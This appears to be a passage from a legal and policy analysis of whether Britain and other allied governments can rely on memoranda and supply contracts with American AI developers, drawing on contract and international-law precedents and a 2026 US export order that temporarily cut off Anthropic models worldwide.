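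Portability deserves priority for that reason. Britain could require its critical services to be able to switch models without waiting for a treaty or a gigafactory. The fallback model would be weaker than the best American one, but it would be available on the day access was cut off.

### Britain and Canada share what they know

The agreement that Britain and Canada renewed on 13 October 2026 is a much smaller form of pooling. It builds on a May 2024 partnership between their AI safety institutes. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will develop compatible standards for AI security and hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them. They will also share more information about risks, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports.

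They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. These could be useful if a company showed a model to only one institute and its terms let that institute share the results. The announcement includes no budget, joint model or shared computing capacity, and it gives neither government a right to demand anything from a developer. If every American company withheld its next model from both countries, their testers could not evaluate those models, however good their methods were.

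## Does a memorandum or a contract bind the company?

A memorandum that disclaims legal force does not bind the company, but a supply contract does. However, the developers' published terms excuse them from performing the contract if the home state imposes a ban, which is what junior partners fear most. Neither kind of document binds the home state.

### Why an English court would not enforce the memoranda

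Under English law, an agreement is a contract only if the parties intend it to be legally binding and its terms are definite enough for a court to apply. Courts normally presume that intention in business dealings, but the parties can rule it out in writing, as DSIT and the developers did in all three British memoranda.

A leading case on such wording is *Rose & Frank v Crompton* (1925). An American firm, Rose and Frank, had a long-term arrangement to sell two English manufacturers' tissue for carbon paper, and the three firms wrote that it was not a "formal or legal agreement". When the manufacturers ended it early, the Americans sued. The House of Lords held that the arrangement bound nobody, but that the orders the manufacturers had already accepted were contracts. A government that buys AI services after signing a memorandum is in much the same position and can enforce the purchase but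 not the wider promise of cooperation.

Deleting the disclaimer would not make the deals much easier to enforce. Most activities in the OpenAI memorandum are things the two sides "may" do or explore, and the House of Lords decided in *Walford v Miles* (1992) that even an express agreement to negotiate in good faith is too uncertain to enforce. Google's promise of "priority technical access" has more substance, but neither side defined it, so a judge would have little to enforce.

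The disclaimer leaves other binding agreements between the same parties intact, so a confidentiality agreement or a purchase contract remains enforceable. But Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement both supersede any other understanding about the services, so a department that bought on those terms would struggle to argue that an earlier memorandum entitled it to more.

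A company that ignores its memorandum still risks some political damage. Ministers can complain in public, warn other governments and refuse to sign further agreements. That matters to a developer that wants to sell to the public sector, but the vague wording that would defeat a lawsuit also weakens the complaint. A minister who publicised the deal may also not want to draw attention to its failure. Ministers could not simply shut the company out of government work, because British procurement law allows departments to exclude suppliers for serious breaches of earlier public contracts, and a memorandum is not a public contract.

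Reputation probably gives a company more reason to keep a promise when the promise is specific and many governments are watching, as when the leading American developers met the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks.

### A company's signature does not make a treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. Two governments can therefore make a treaty and call it a memorandum if they mean it to bind them. A company is not a state, so under this definition a government and a company cannot make a treaty, however they word their agreement.

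Britain tested this point as the home state of a company that held an oil concession in Iran. Iran cancelled the concession in 1932, and Britain complained to the Council of the League of Nations. With the League's help, the company and the Iranian government agreed a new concession in 1933. Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, and Britain took the case to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Iran's declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction covered only disputes about treaties, and the judges read it as limited to treaties Iran had accepted after ratifying the declaration in 1932. Britain therefore argued that the 1933 concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty with Britain.

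In *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co* (1952), the ICJ decided by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction. The majority called the concession "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". The League's involvement did not change this, because Britain had been protecting one of its companies and Iran had promised Britain only that it would negotiate with that company. The court did not rule on whether the nationalisation was lawful.

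They also found that Iran, whose position a junior partner would be in today, could not claim from the British government any rights it held against the company. By the same reasoning, if OpenAI broke a supply contract with Britain, the British government could not demand the model from the US government. American help in arranging the deal would probably make no difference. The US Commerce Department's export programme supports OpenAI's partnership with Chile, but Britain did at least as much for its oil company in 1933 and still did not become a party to the concession.

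Britain also relied on an earlier case about customs zones on the French–Swiss border. The ICJ rejected the comparison because customs directly concerned the two countries, whereas the Iranian dispute arose from a private concession. A lawyer might argue that access to a frontier model is a public matter between states, as customs are. That argument might help to interpret a promise the US government had already made, but it could not create a promise if the government had made none.

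### The Texaco award

One arbitrator has nevertheless decided that a state and a company can choose international law to govern their contract. In 1973 Libya nationalised 51% of the oil concessions held by Texaco and a partner company, and it took the rest after they began arbitration. In 1977 the sole arbitrator, the French law professor René-Jean Dupuy, decided that international law governed the concessions, that Libya had broken them, and that he could order it to perform them. Some months later the parties settled for crude oil worth $152 million, according to *International Law and the Internationalized Contract* (Fatouros, 1980).

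The companies were relying on three linked clauses, which the former ICJ judge Christopher Greenwood explains in a lecture, *International Arbitration and the Rule of Law* (2022):

- a stabilisation clause, under which the companies' rights "shall not be altered except by mutual agreement"
- a governing-law clause, which chose the principles that Libyan and international law had in common and, where there were none, general principles of law
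- an arbitration clause that either side could use, and that the other could not defeat by staying away

Each clause depended on the others. A state can change its own law, so its promise not to alter a contract gives little protection if that law alone governs the contract. Greenwood points out that virtually every government, including the American and British ones, had cancelled the gold clauses that protected lenders against currency losses in the 1920s.

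Two other arbitrators read much the same wording differently. In BP's case, Gunnar Lagergren applied general principles of law and refused to order Libya to perform the contract, which left BP with a claim for damages. In the Libyan American Oil Company's case, Sobhi Mahmassani applied Libyan law moderated by international law and awarded $66 million in "equitable" damages without explaining how he reached the figure. Libya had nationalised BP's concession in reprisal for British policy in the Gulf, so even a carefully protected contract did not keep BP out of a dispute between governments.

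Libya did not take part in any of the three cases, and Fatouros doubts that such one-sided proceedings can examine the issues fully. He also sees some "bootstrapping" in the Texaco award, because Dupuy used international law to show that the parties were free to choose international law. By then, governments had removed similar wording from several of the oil agreements that Dupuy cited. Greenwood thinks the method is largely obsolete, since investors now rely on investment treaties for protection.

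An AI contract would need all three kinds of clause to follow Texaco. None of the British memoranda has them, and the standard terms that Anthropic and OpenAI offer British customers choose Irish law. Even a contract with all three would not prevent a ban by Washington, which would not have signed it, whereas Libya had signed the concessions that it cancelled. A stabilisation clause might stop Britain from changing its own law at a developer's expense, which OpenAI might welcome on copyright.

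Investment treaties also do little to help the junior partner, because they mainly protect foreign companies against host governments. If a host government followed Leicht's advice and cut off a data centre's cheap electricity after a broken promise, the owner might bring a claim under any treaty that covered it. The government would be safer if the electricity contract specified when it could withdraw the supply.

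### What supply contracts promise and excuse

An ordinary contract can oblige a developer to supply its service, but developers' standard terms contain wide exceptions. Michels, Millard and abou Farhat surveyed twenty standard contracts for generative AI services in *Chat Ts&Cs* (2026). Drawing on that survey, the law firm Bristows concludes in *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026) that most vendors leave customers with all the risk of a government ban. After the June order, another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, advised customers in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) to find out what remedies they had, if any, since most AI agreements allow suspension for regulatory compliance.

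Four kinds of clause matter most here. One, found in Anthropic's contracts, requires each side to obey the laws that apply to it, so when American law forbids a delivery, Anthropic keeps to the contract by not delivering.

Export clauses usually put duties on the customer. Anthropic's customers may not give people or countries access if US law prohibits it, and OpenAI makes customers "solely responsible" for ensuring that their use complies with trade law. Neither company promises in these terms to apply for an export licence for a customer.

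Suspension clauses let the company stop the service while the contract continues. Anthropic may suspend service if it reasonably believes the law prohibits supply, or if supplying the customer would materially increase its costs. It must make reasonable efforts to give notice and restore the service, but it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. OpenAI may suspend a customer when the law requires it, and must also make reasonable efforts to give notice first.

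The fourth kind, force majeure, excuses a party that fails to perform because of events beyond its reasonable control. OpenAI's list of such events includes "governmental action". The clause does not excuse payment, so a customer might still owe money for a service that the government had stopped. A more recent version in ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' terms, has the same exception for payments.

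Even without a ban, Anthropic's standard terms would not guarantee three years of access, because the company can end the contract for any reason on thirty days' notice. OpenAI's terms are firmer, because the order form sets a fixed period and OpenAI can end the agreement early mainly for insolvency or a serious breach that the customer fails to fix. But OpenAI can also update the services, and if an update materially reduces what they do, the customer's remedy is to end the agreement.

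Both companies generally limit damages to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and both exclude lost profits. Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute, the loss a government would most want to recover if its service were cut off.

A government does not have to accept any of this. Bristows has found that vendors will negotiate when a deal is large or strategic enough. It suggests treating regulatory change separately from force majeure and requiring the provider to give proper notice, try to overcome the disruption and resume service quickly. The contract could also let the customer leave without penalty, or pay less if the provider falls back on a weaker model. Bristows would make the provider responsible for identifying export restrictions and getting the permits, while the customer promises to respect their conditions.

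### What a court ordered AstraZeneca to do

The European Union's dispute with AstraZeneca shows how far a court can go in enforcing a definite contract. In January 2021 the company announced that it could not deliver all the Covid-19 vaccine doses in its contract with the EU. The Commission began the contract's dispute procedure in March, then sued in Brussels for 90 million doses by the end of June. AstraZeneca argued that it had promised only "best reasonable efforts" and that the production delays were unavoidable, according to Alliance News' *AstraZeneca and EU reach settlement over vaccine dispute*.

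In June the court ordered the company to deliver 50 million doses: 15 million by 26 July, 20 million by 23 August and 15 million by 27 September (WiredGov, *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU*, 2021). AstraZeneca would owe €10 for each missing dose, or €500 million if it delivered none.

The judge's reasons are more useful to a contract drafter than the size of the penalty. The contract named a British factory, run by Oxford Biomedica, that had twice the yield of the other sites, but AstraZeneca had kept the factory's output for British customers. The company had also warranted that it had no obligations that conflicted with the EU contract, and the judge found that its commitments to Britain did. These findings come from the European Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021), which quotes the ruling at length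 but is the winning side's account. "Best reasonable efforts" did not protect the company, because the judge could compare its efforts with the factories and warranties in the contract.

The order was a limited victory. It required 80.2 million doses by late September, counting earlier deliveries, and DW reported that AstraZeneca had already supplied 70 million. The EU had also asked for a penalty of €10 per dose *per day*. In September the two sides settled, agreeing to a new schedule of 60 million doses by the end of that month, 75 million by the end of the year and 65 million after that.

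A government buying AI could copy the parts of the contract that worked. It could specify how much computing capacity it was entitled to, which data centres would provide it, and the maximum delay between a model's American and British releases. It could also ask for a warranty that nobody else had a prior claim on that capacity. In Anthropic's standard terms, the company and its customers warrant little beyond their authority to sign and their compliance with their own corporate rules. A stronger warranty would help against a developer that rationed access in favour of American customers.

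The court order in the AstraZeneca case came about five months after the company's announcement, and a frontier developer may have replaced its model in that time. AI customers may not get to court at all, since the standard terms send most disputes to a private arbitrator, although Anthropic's terms preserve each side's right to seek equitable relief, including injunctions. English judges would also usually rather award damages than order a company to keep running a service.

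Most importantly, AstraZeneca was free to deliver, and the judge found that it had chosen not to. If American law made it an offence for an AI developer to deliver, a European court could perhaps still set a penalty for non-delivery. The developer would then have to break one law or the other, and it would probably pay the penalty rather than deliver.

### Who is bound

A contract normally binds only the parties that sign it, and the company that signs may not control the model. Under Anthropic's standard terms, British customers contract with Anthropic Ireland, Limited, and American customers with Anthropic, PBC. According to OpenAI's data processing addendum (OpenAI (2025)), since January 2026 British customers' data terms have been with an American company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, and those of customers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland with OpenAI's Irish company. Google LLC signed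 Britain's DeepMind memorandum, but its parent, Alphabet, did not.

A parent company is not liable for a subsidiary's contracts just because it owns the subsidiary. A government could therefore win its case against an Irish subsidiary that had few assets and no authority over the model. The government should ask the parent to sign the contract too, or to guarantee the subsidiary's performance.

What happens to a contract when a developer is sold depends on what the buyer acquires. If it buys the developer's shares, the developer is still the same legal person and its contracts continue. If it buys the models and data centres instead, it takes on the contract only if the seller transfers it. Anthropic may transfer a contract without the customer's consent when it sells substantially all of its business, and OpenAI may do so on thirty days' notice. These clauses allow a transfer but don't require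 one, so a seller could sell the model and keep the contract, leaving the customer with a claim against a company that no longer had anything to supply. A careful government would require any buyer of the model to take over its contract, and reserve a right to end the contract if it distrusted the buyer.

The company's home state is not a party, as Iran's position in 1952 shows, and rival companies aren't either. If OpenAI stopped supplying Britain, Anthropic would have no duty to take over, and it might be short of capacity when every other OpenAI customer was also looking for a replacement. A government that wants a second supplier has to reserve capacity with it in advance.

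The junior partner's own firms may also be unable to enforce the deal, although Leicht's framework agreements are meant to cover them. English law lets an outsider enforce a contract term if the parties meant to give it that right, but OpenAI's standard terms exclude all such rights. A British hospital or bank would need its own contract, or a clause in the government's agreement allowing it to sue.

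### Three years' access, with a ban in year two

Suppose a country buys three years' access to a developer's best model and pays £100 million at the start of each year. Three months into the second year, the developer's home state forbids supply. The country has paid £200 million and is still owed nine months of service, worth £75 million. Another £100 million is due at the start of the third year.

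| What the country wants | Under standard terms | Under a well-negotiated contract |
|---|---|---|
| To keep using the model | No right to it | No right to it unless the home state issues a licence |
| The £75 million back | Doubtful; OpenAI's fees are generally non-refundable | A refund for each day without service |
| Not to pay for year three | OpenAI may still claim a minimum commitment; an Anthropic customer can leave | A right to leave without penalty |
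| The cost of switching supplier | Anthropic excludes it | A sum fixed in advance |
| A weaker model meanwhile | Whatever the developer still offers | Models outside the ban, at a lower price |
| Help with a licence | No duty to apply | A duty to apply promptly and report progress |
| The lost months | No extension | Extra time at the end of the contract |
| Compensation from the home state | No contractual claim | No contractual claim |

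The country might argue that the ban had ended the contract. Under English law, a contract is frustrated when an unforeseen event makes performance illegal or impossible. A 1943 statute then lets the customer recover money it has paid, less an allowance for the supplier's expenses, and cancels payments not yet due. But judges rarely find frustration where the contract already deals with the event, as suspension and force majeure clauses do. A ban of a few weeks would probably be too short to frustrate the contract, and a ban after June 2026 would be hard to call unforeseen. Ireland, whose law governs both developers' standard terms for British customers, has no equivalent statute.

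The place of performance could also matter. English courts generally won't enforce a duty that has become illegal in the country where the party must perform it, but illegality in that party's home country is not enough on its own. If a contract under English law required a developer to run the model entirely within Britain and had no force majeure clause, the developer might owe damages despite an American ban. However, the developer's lawyers would probably include such a clause.

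Money is the most that a company can safely promise. Even during a ban, it can usually refund a customer or pay for the move to another supplier, because such payments do not give anyone access to the model. The country would in effect be buying insurance against US government action, and the developer would charge for it. The country would still need a fallback model, and if an American developer had made that model, it might need US permission to receive the weights.

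The developer might also lose its excuse if it had helped to cause the ban. Anthropic's force majeure clause covers only circumstances beyond its reasonable control. A customer could argue that the clause does not cover an order the company had provoked, for instance by giving a restricted model to a partner that officials distrusted. It is also unclear whether a developer could stop supplying merely because officials had asked it to. OpenAI may suspend a service when the law requires it, which a request does not do, although OpenAI's lawyers could try to argue that a request counts as "governmental action".

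## Can the US government override a company's promise? The export order of June 2026

The US government can override a company's promise, and it did so in June 2026. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter forbidding it to let foreign nationals use its two newest models without a licence. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, regardless of what it had promised its customers. Officials needed no new statute or published rule to do this, and no court has decided whether it was legal.

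### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The US government and AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). British testers had therefore seen the model early, but this did not keep it available in Britain.

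Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to export either model or to give access to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented a customer that later sued over the order, writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older ones running.

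Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn. He gave no details. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models, including a rival's, could find the same flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), sets out both accounts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in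 July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). But on the day of the order, Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the talks became daily. Britain and the G7 made their own requests for access that month but did not win an exemption. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, allowing the company to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" listed in an annex.

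Accounts of that list differ. DW described the recipients as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), which quotes the letter, puts the number at more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Reuters' source gave the same figure, which is probably more accurate than DW's description, and said that many of the recipients were Glasswing members.

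Lutnick also exempted the listed institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. A French engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a French company could not. Lutnick was now restricting access by organisation rather than by a person's nationality, and every organisation on the list was American. He did not mention Fable 5.

He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing it. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

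### What Anthropic gave in return

The withdrawal came with conditions. According to Spencer Fane and DW, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the US government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

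Anthropic's own announcement lists more commitments. The company promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, access to the safeguards around them, and staff to help with the testing. It also promised to quickly report serious ways of bypassing those safeguards, set aside computing capacity and dedicated teams for joint research, and work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. It had already trained a new safety filter, which it said blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time.

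The two lists overlap, but it is unclear whether Lutnick could treat a breach of Anthropic's longer list as a reason to reimpose the order. Spencer Fane points out that the specific terms remain undisclosed and that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the requirement. He also did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal.

A junior partner should worry most about the words "should circumstances change". Anthropic could keep every promise it made to Washington and still have to cut off a foreign customer, who could not know in advance which changes would lead to a cutoff. The customer also had no part in the settlement. Anthropic offered Washington early access and dedicated staff, while foreign governments got back a product they had been able to buy on 9 June.

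### How a private letter became a worldwide ban

The order's legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check their products against it.

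An is-informed letter is quicker. BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named item, and the requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. A letter barring every foreigner from a product already on general sale was unprecedented.

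Kessler told Congress that the letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The departments did not conduct such a review in June. An ally's diplomats deal mostly with the State Department, and even if their contacts there had thought the order a mistake, those contacts had no formal opportunity to object.

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

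Neither power obviously covers a British hospital that sends questions to Fable 5 over the internet. The department also had to treat the hospital's use of the model as an export. The regulations already treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". If a Californian firm shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer in its own office, the law may treat this as an export to Canada. In June the department treated anyone's remote use of the models as a release too.

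### Why lawyers doubted it

Rozenshtein separates three things officials might have been trying to control. Of these, the model's weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on the developer's servers and never reach customers, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.

Officials might instead control what the model produces. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Some answers might qualify, but most clearly would not. A ban on all use would therefore have to depend on the claim that the safeguards could not be trusted to block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

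Past practice gives the least support to control over access itself. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. This suggests that its members did not think BIS already had that power.

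Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely defence, which is that access to a model eventually gives away the technology. A rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused foreign developers of doing this. The essay replies that engineers can sometimes work back from an ordinary finished program to its source code, but the regulations still don't treat giving a foreign national the finished program as a deemed export. If the possibility of such laborious reverse engineering doesn't make access an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should.

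The people the order affected also did not match the stated danger. The military intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick's order applied equally to Canada, Japan and China. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

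On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it controls an emerging technology. They also asked what would persuade officials to restore access and who would decide.

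Rozenshtein, who was more favourable to the government than most, considered its legal framework "at least facially plausible". But he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess which provisions Lutnick had used. The lawyers who had seen the text were more doubtful. Judging by the arguments available, the department might well have lost in court.

This is less comforting for a junior partner than it sounds. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it the same evening, and any sensible company would do the same when its staff might face prosecution. The department could also strengthen its case next time. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control under its temporary category for new technologies, and Congress could finish passing the remote access bill.

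### A lawsuit without a ruling

One customer, the American company Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and indicated that it would also seek an injunction against its enforcement, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion told the court that it had a "contractual right and license to access and use" Fable 5, which was integral to its platform. Legion's contract had not kept the model running, and its remedy, if it had one, was to challenge the order itself.

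It argued that the department had exceeded the 2018 Act. It also relied on a law that stops the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials", a category meant to protect the free flow of information. The second argument was riskier because the order rested on export law, not those emergency powers.

Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge decided whether using a model remotely is an export, so the department can make the same claim again. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, warned that every company building on American AI faced the same threat of arbitrary disruption. She has an interest in saying so, but the outcome is consistent with her warning.

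Anthropic won a different case against the administration. The Pentagon had taken measures against the company for refusing to allow certain military uses of its models, and in February had labelled it a supply chain risk. A federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic in August. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Lin had temporarily blocked the label earlier in the proceedings. The ruling did not concern export law and does not make the June order unlawful. It does suggest that a developer can get help from an American court, although the final ruling came about six months after the label.

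### What foreign organisations lost

No source gives a reliable count of the foreign organisations that lost access to Mythos 5. Project Glasswing began in April with roughly 50 partners. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, based in more than 15 countries. Some of these were American, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Only a small number of partners received Mythos 5 at its release a week later.

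The Reuters report in Aaj TV's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organisations* (2026) puts the programme at about 100 members, half of what Anthropic's figures imply. Reuters may have counted only members already admitted, or its source may have used an older list. Either way, the number of foreign organisations using Mythos 5 on 12 June was probably much smaller than 150.

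Those affected included Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency, all of which had joined on 2 June, barely ten days before the order, according to Herald Business. The agency is a public body, so the order affected an allied government's cyber defenders as well as private firms. ENISA also lost its offer.

These organisations lost a tool for finding weaknesses in their own software before attackers did. Glasswing's first partners had used an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. The order named only the two new models, so foreign partners may have been able to keep using the preview, which would have made their loss much smaller.

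Far more people lost Fable 5. Anthropic said it was deployed to hundreds of millions of people but gave no breakdown by country. Users had had the model for only three days, and most could return to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's previous public model. Businesses whose software automatically adopted the newest model had more to sort out. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned them to look for hidden connections to the model in sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents. The order would have done much more damage if it had come a year after release.

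| Period | Listed US organisations | Foreign Glasswing partners | Other customers worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Fable 5; Mythos 5 for a few | Fable 5; Mythos 5 for a few at most | Fable 5 |
| 12–26 June | Neither model | Neither model | Neither model |
| 26–30 June | Mythos 5 | Neither model | Neither model |
| From 1 July | Both models | Fable 5; Mythos 5 still under discussion with Washington | Fable 5 |

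The last row is easy to miss because Anthropic's headline on 1 July announced that access to both models had been restored, while the text below it described Mythos 5 as back only for a set of US organisations. The company was still coordinating with the government over its other partners, American and foreign. Although it no longer formally needed a licence to serve them, in practice it was waiting for the government's agreement, and ENISA was not confirmed as a user until September. For foreign cyber defenders, the interruption therefore lasted longer than the eighteen days of the order.

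### The request to OpenAI

The US government got a similar result from OpenAI without any published order. On 26 June, the day Lutnick approved his list for Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The company had shown officials what the model could do, and would now release it to "a small group of trusted partners", whose names it had given to the government.

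OpenAI called this a short-term step and the best way to reach a wider release within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was more critical on X, where he called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

The request is in some ways harder to deal with than the order. Legion could ask a judge to cancel Lutnick's letter, but a foreign customer waiting for GPT-5.6 had no legal decision to challenge. OpenAI had probably not broken a contract either, since it had not yet put the model on sale. Even Leicht's "access parity" might not have helped, because it covers only models on commercial sale in America, and a release to a few approved partners is arguably not a commercial release. A developer could keep a model at that stage for months without breaking its promise.

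President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave officials up to 30 days with a new model if its developer agreed. The order expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later Lutnick imposed a licensing requirement on Anthropic under a different law. When officials made their request to OpenAI, the company had already seen what they could do to a developer that resisted.

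Kessler more or less confirmed this in July. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Participation may still be legally voluntary, but OpenAI would have taken a serious commercial risk by refusing.

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

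The White House launched a programme called Gold Eagle on 14 July. Officially, it is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Companies and agencies report the flaws they find, and the government helps to verify them and decide which to fix first, according to the White House (2026). The June executive order told the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry" (Mayer Brown, 2026). The launch announcement contains nothing about deciding who may use a model.

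On 17 July, however, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need government approval for new partners in Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme. One of them said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is "voluntary". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* includes both accounts, though its headline presents White House control as fact. Quartz (2026) repeats CNBC's account without independent confirmation.

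Officials probably had a say over the partner lists, since Lutnick had approved Anthropic's list in June and OpenAI had handed over the names of its partners. It is less certain that they used Gold Eagle to do this, because that claim comes from one unnamed person and does not match the programme's published purpose. The official's denial is also consistent with an informal arrangement, in which a company shows officials its proposed partners and drops any they object to, without anyone signing an approval.

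By August the administration had drafted the voluntary framework the executive order called for, but did not plan to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that models under review would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and that officials from several agencies would take part. It was unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether any foreign government could be one.

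So a British negotiator could not look up what Britain had to do to qualify. They could ask Anthropic to nominate AISI or a British bank as a partner, and Anthropic might agree, but it could not say whether US officials would object.

### Why the next order might last longer

The June order supports Woodward and Rogoyski's point about tougher contracts. Paying customers and Glasswing members that Anthropic had vetted lost access to the models, even though the company wanted to keep serving both. Anthropic did not breach its memorandum with Britain, but only because the memorandum had never promised anyone a model.

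The order is weaker evidence that Washington will use AI to put pressure on its allies. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis argues that, whether or not the order was a sensible response to the security concern, nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the motive. American customers lost the models too, and a government trying to coerce Europe would presumably have demanded something from it. Still, the first institutions to which officials restored access were all American.

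The administration's quarrel with Anthropic may also have played a part. The administration reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. If the quarrel did contribute, a country that relies on one developer is also exposed to that developer's political troubles, and a second American supplier would be more useful than it would be under a general ban.

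Nobody outside the talks can be sure why Washington gave way so quickly. Anthropic had built its new filter, and the department's testers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, so officials could say they had got what they wanted. They also had commercial reasons to settle. Rozenshtein noted at the time that a long ban on a frontier model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Chatham House blamed the administration's erratic policy for confusing markets as two of the largest developers were preparing to sell shares.

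Much of that pressure arose because Americans had lost access to the models too. If a developer with better identity checks cut off only foreign customers, those customers would have fewer allies in Washington, and officials would have less reason to lift the order after eighteen days.

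## Is an informal request enough? British testing in September and October 2026

An informal request from Washington was probably enough to keep at least one frontier model from British testers in September 2026. The White House issued no public order, and Anthropic broke no promise by holding the model back. The evidence that the request caused Anthropic's decision is circumstantial, though, because OpenAI let the same testers examine its leading model at about the same time.

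### What AISI's access consisted of

AISI depends on the developers' goodwill because it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that changing this would take legislation. They credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests.

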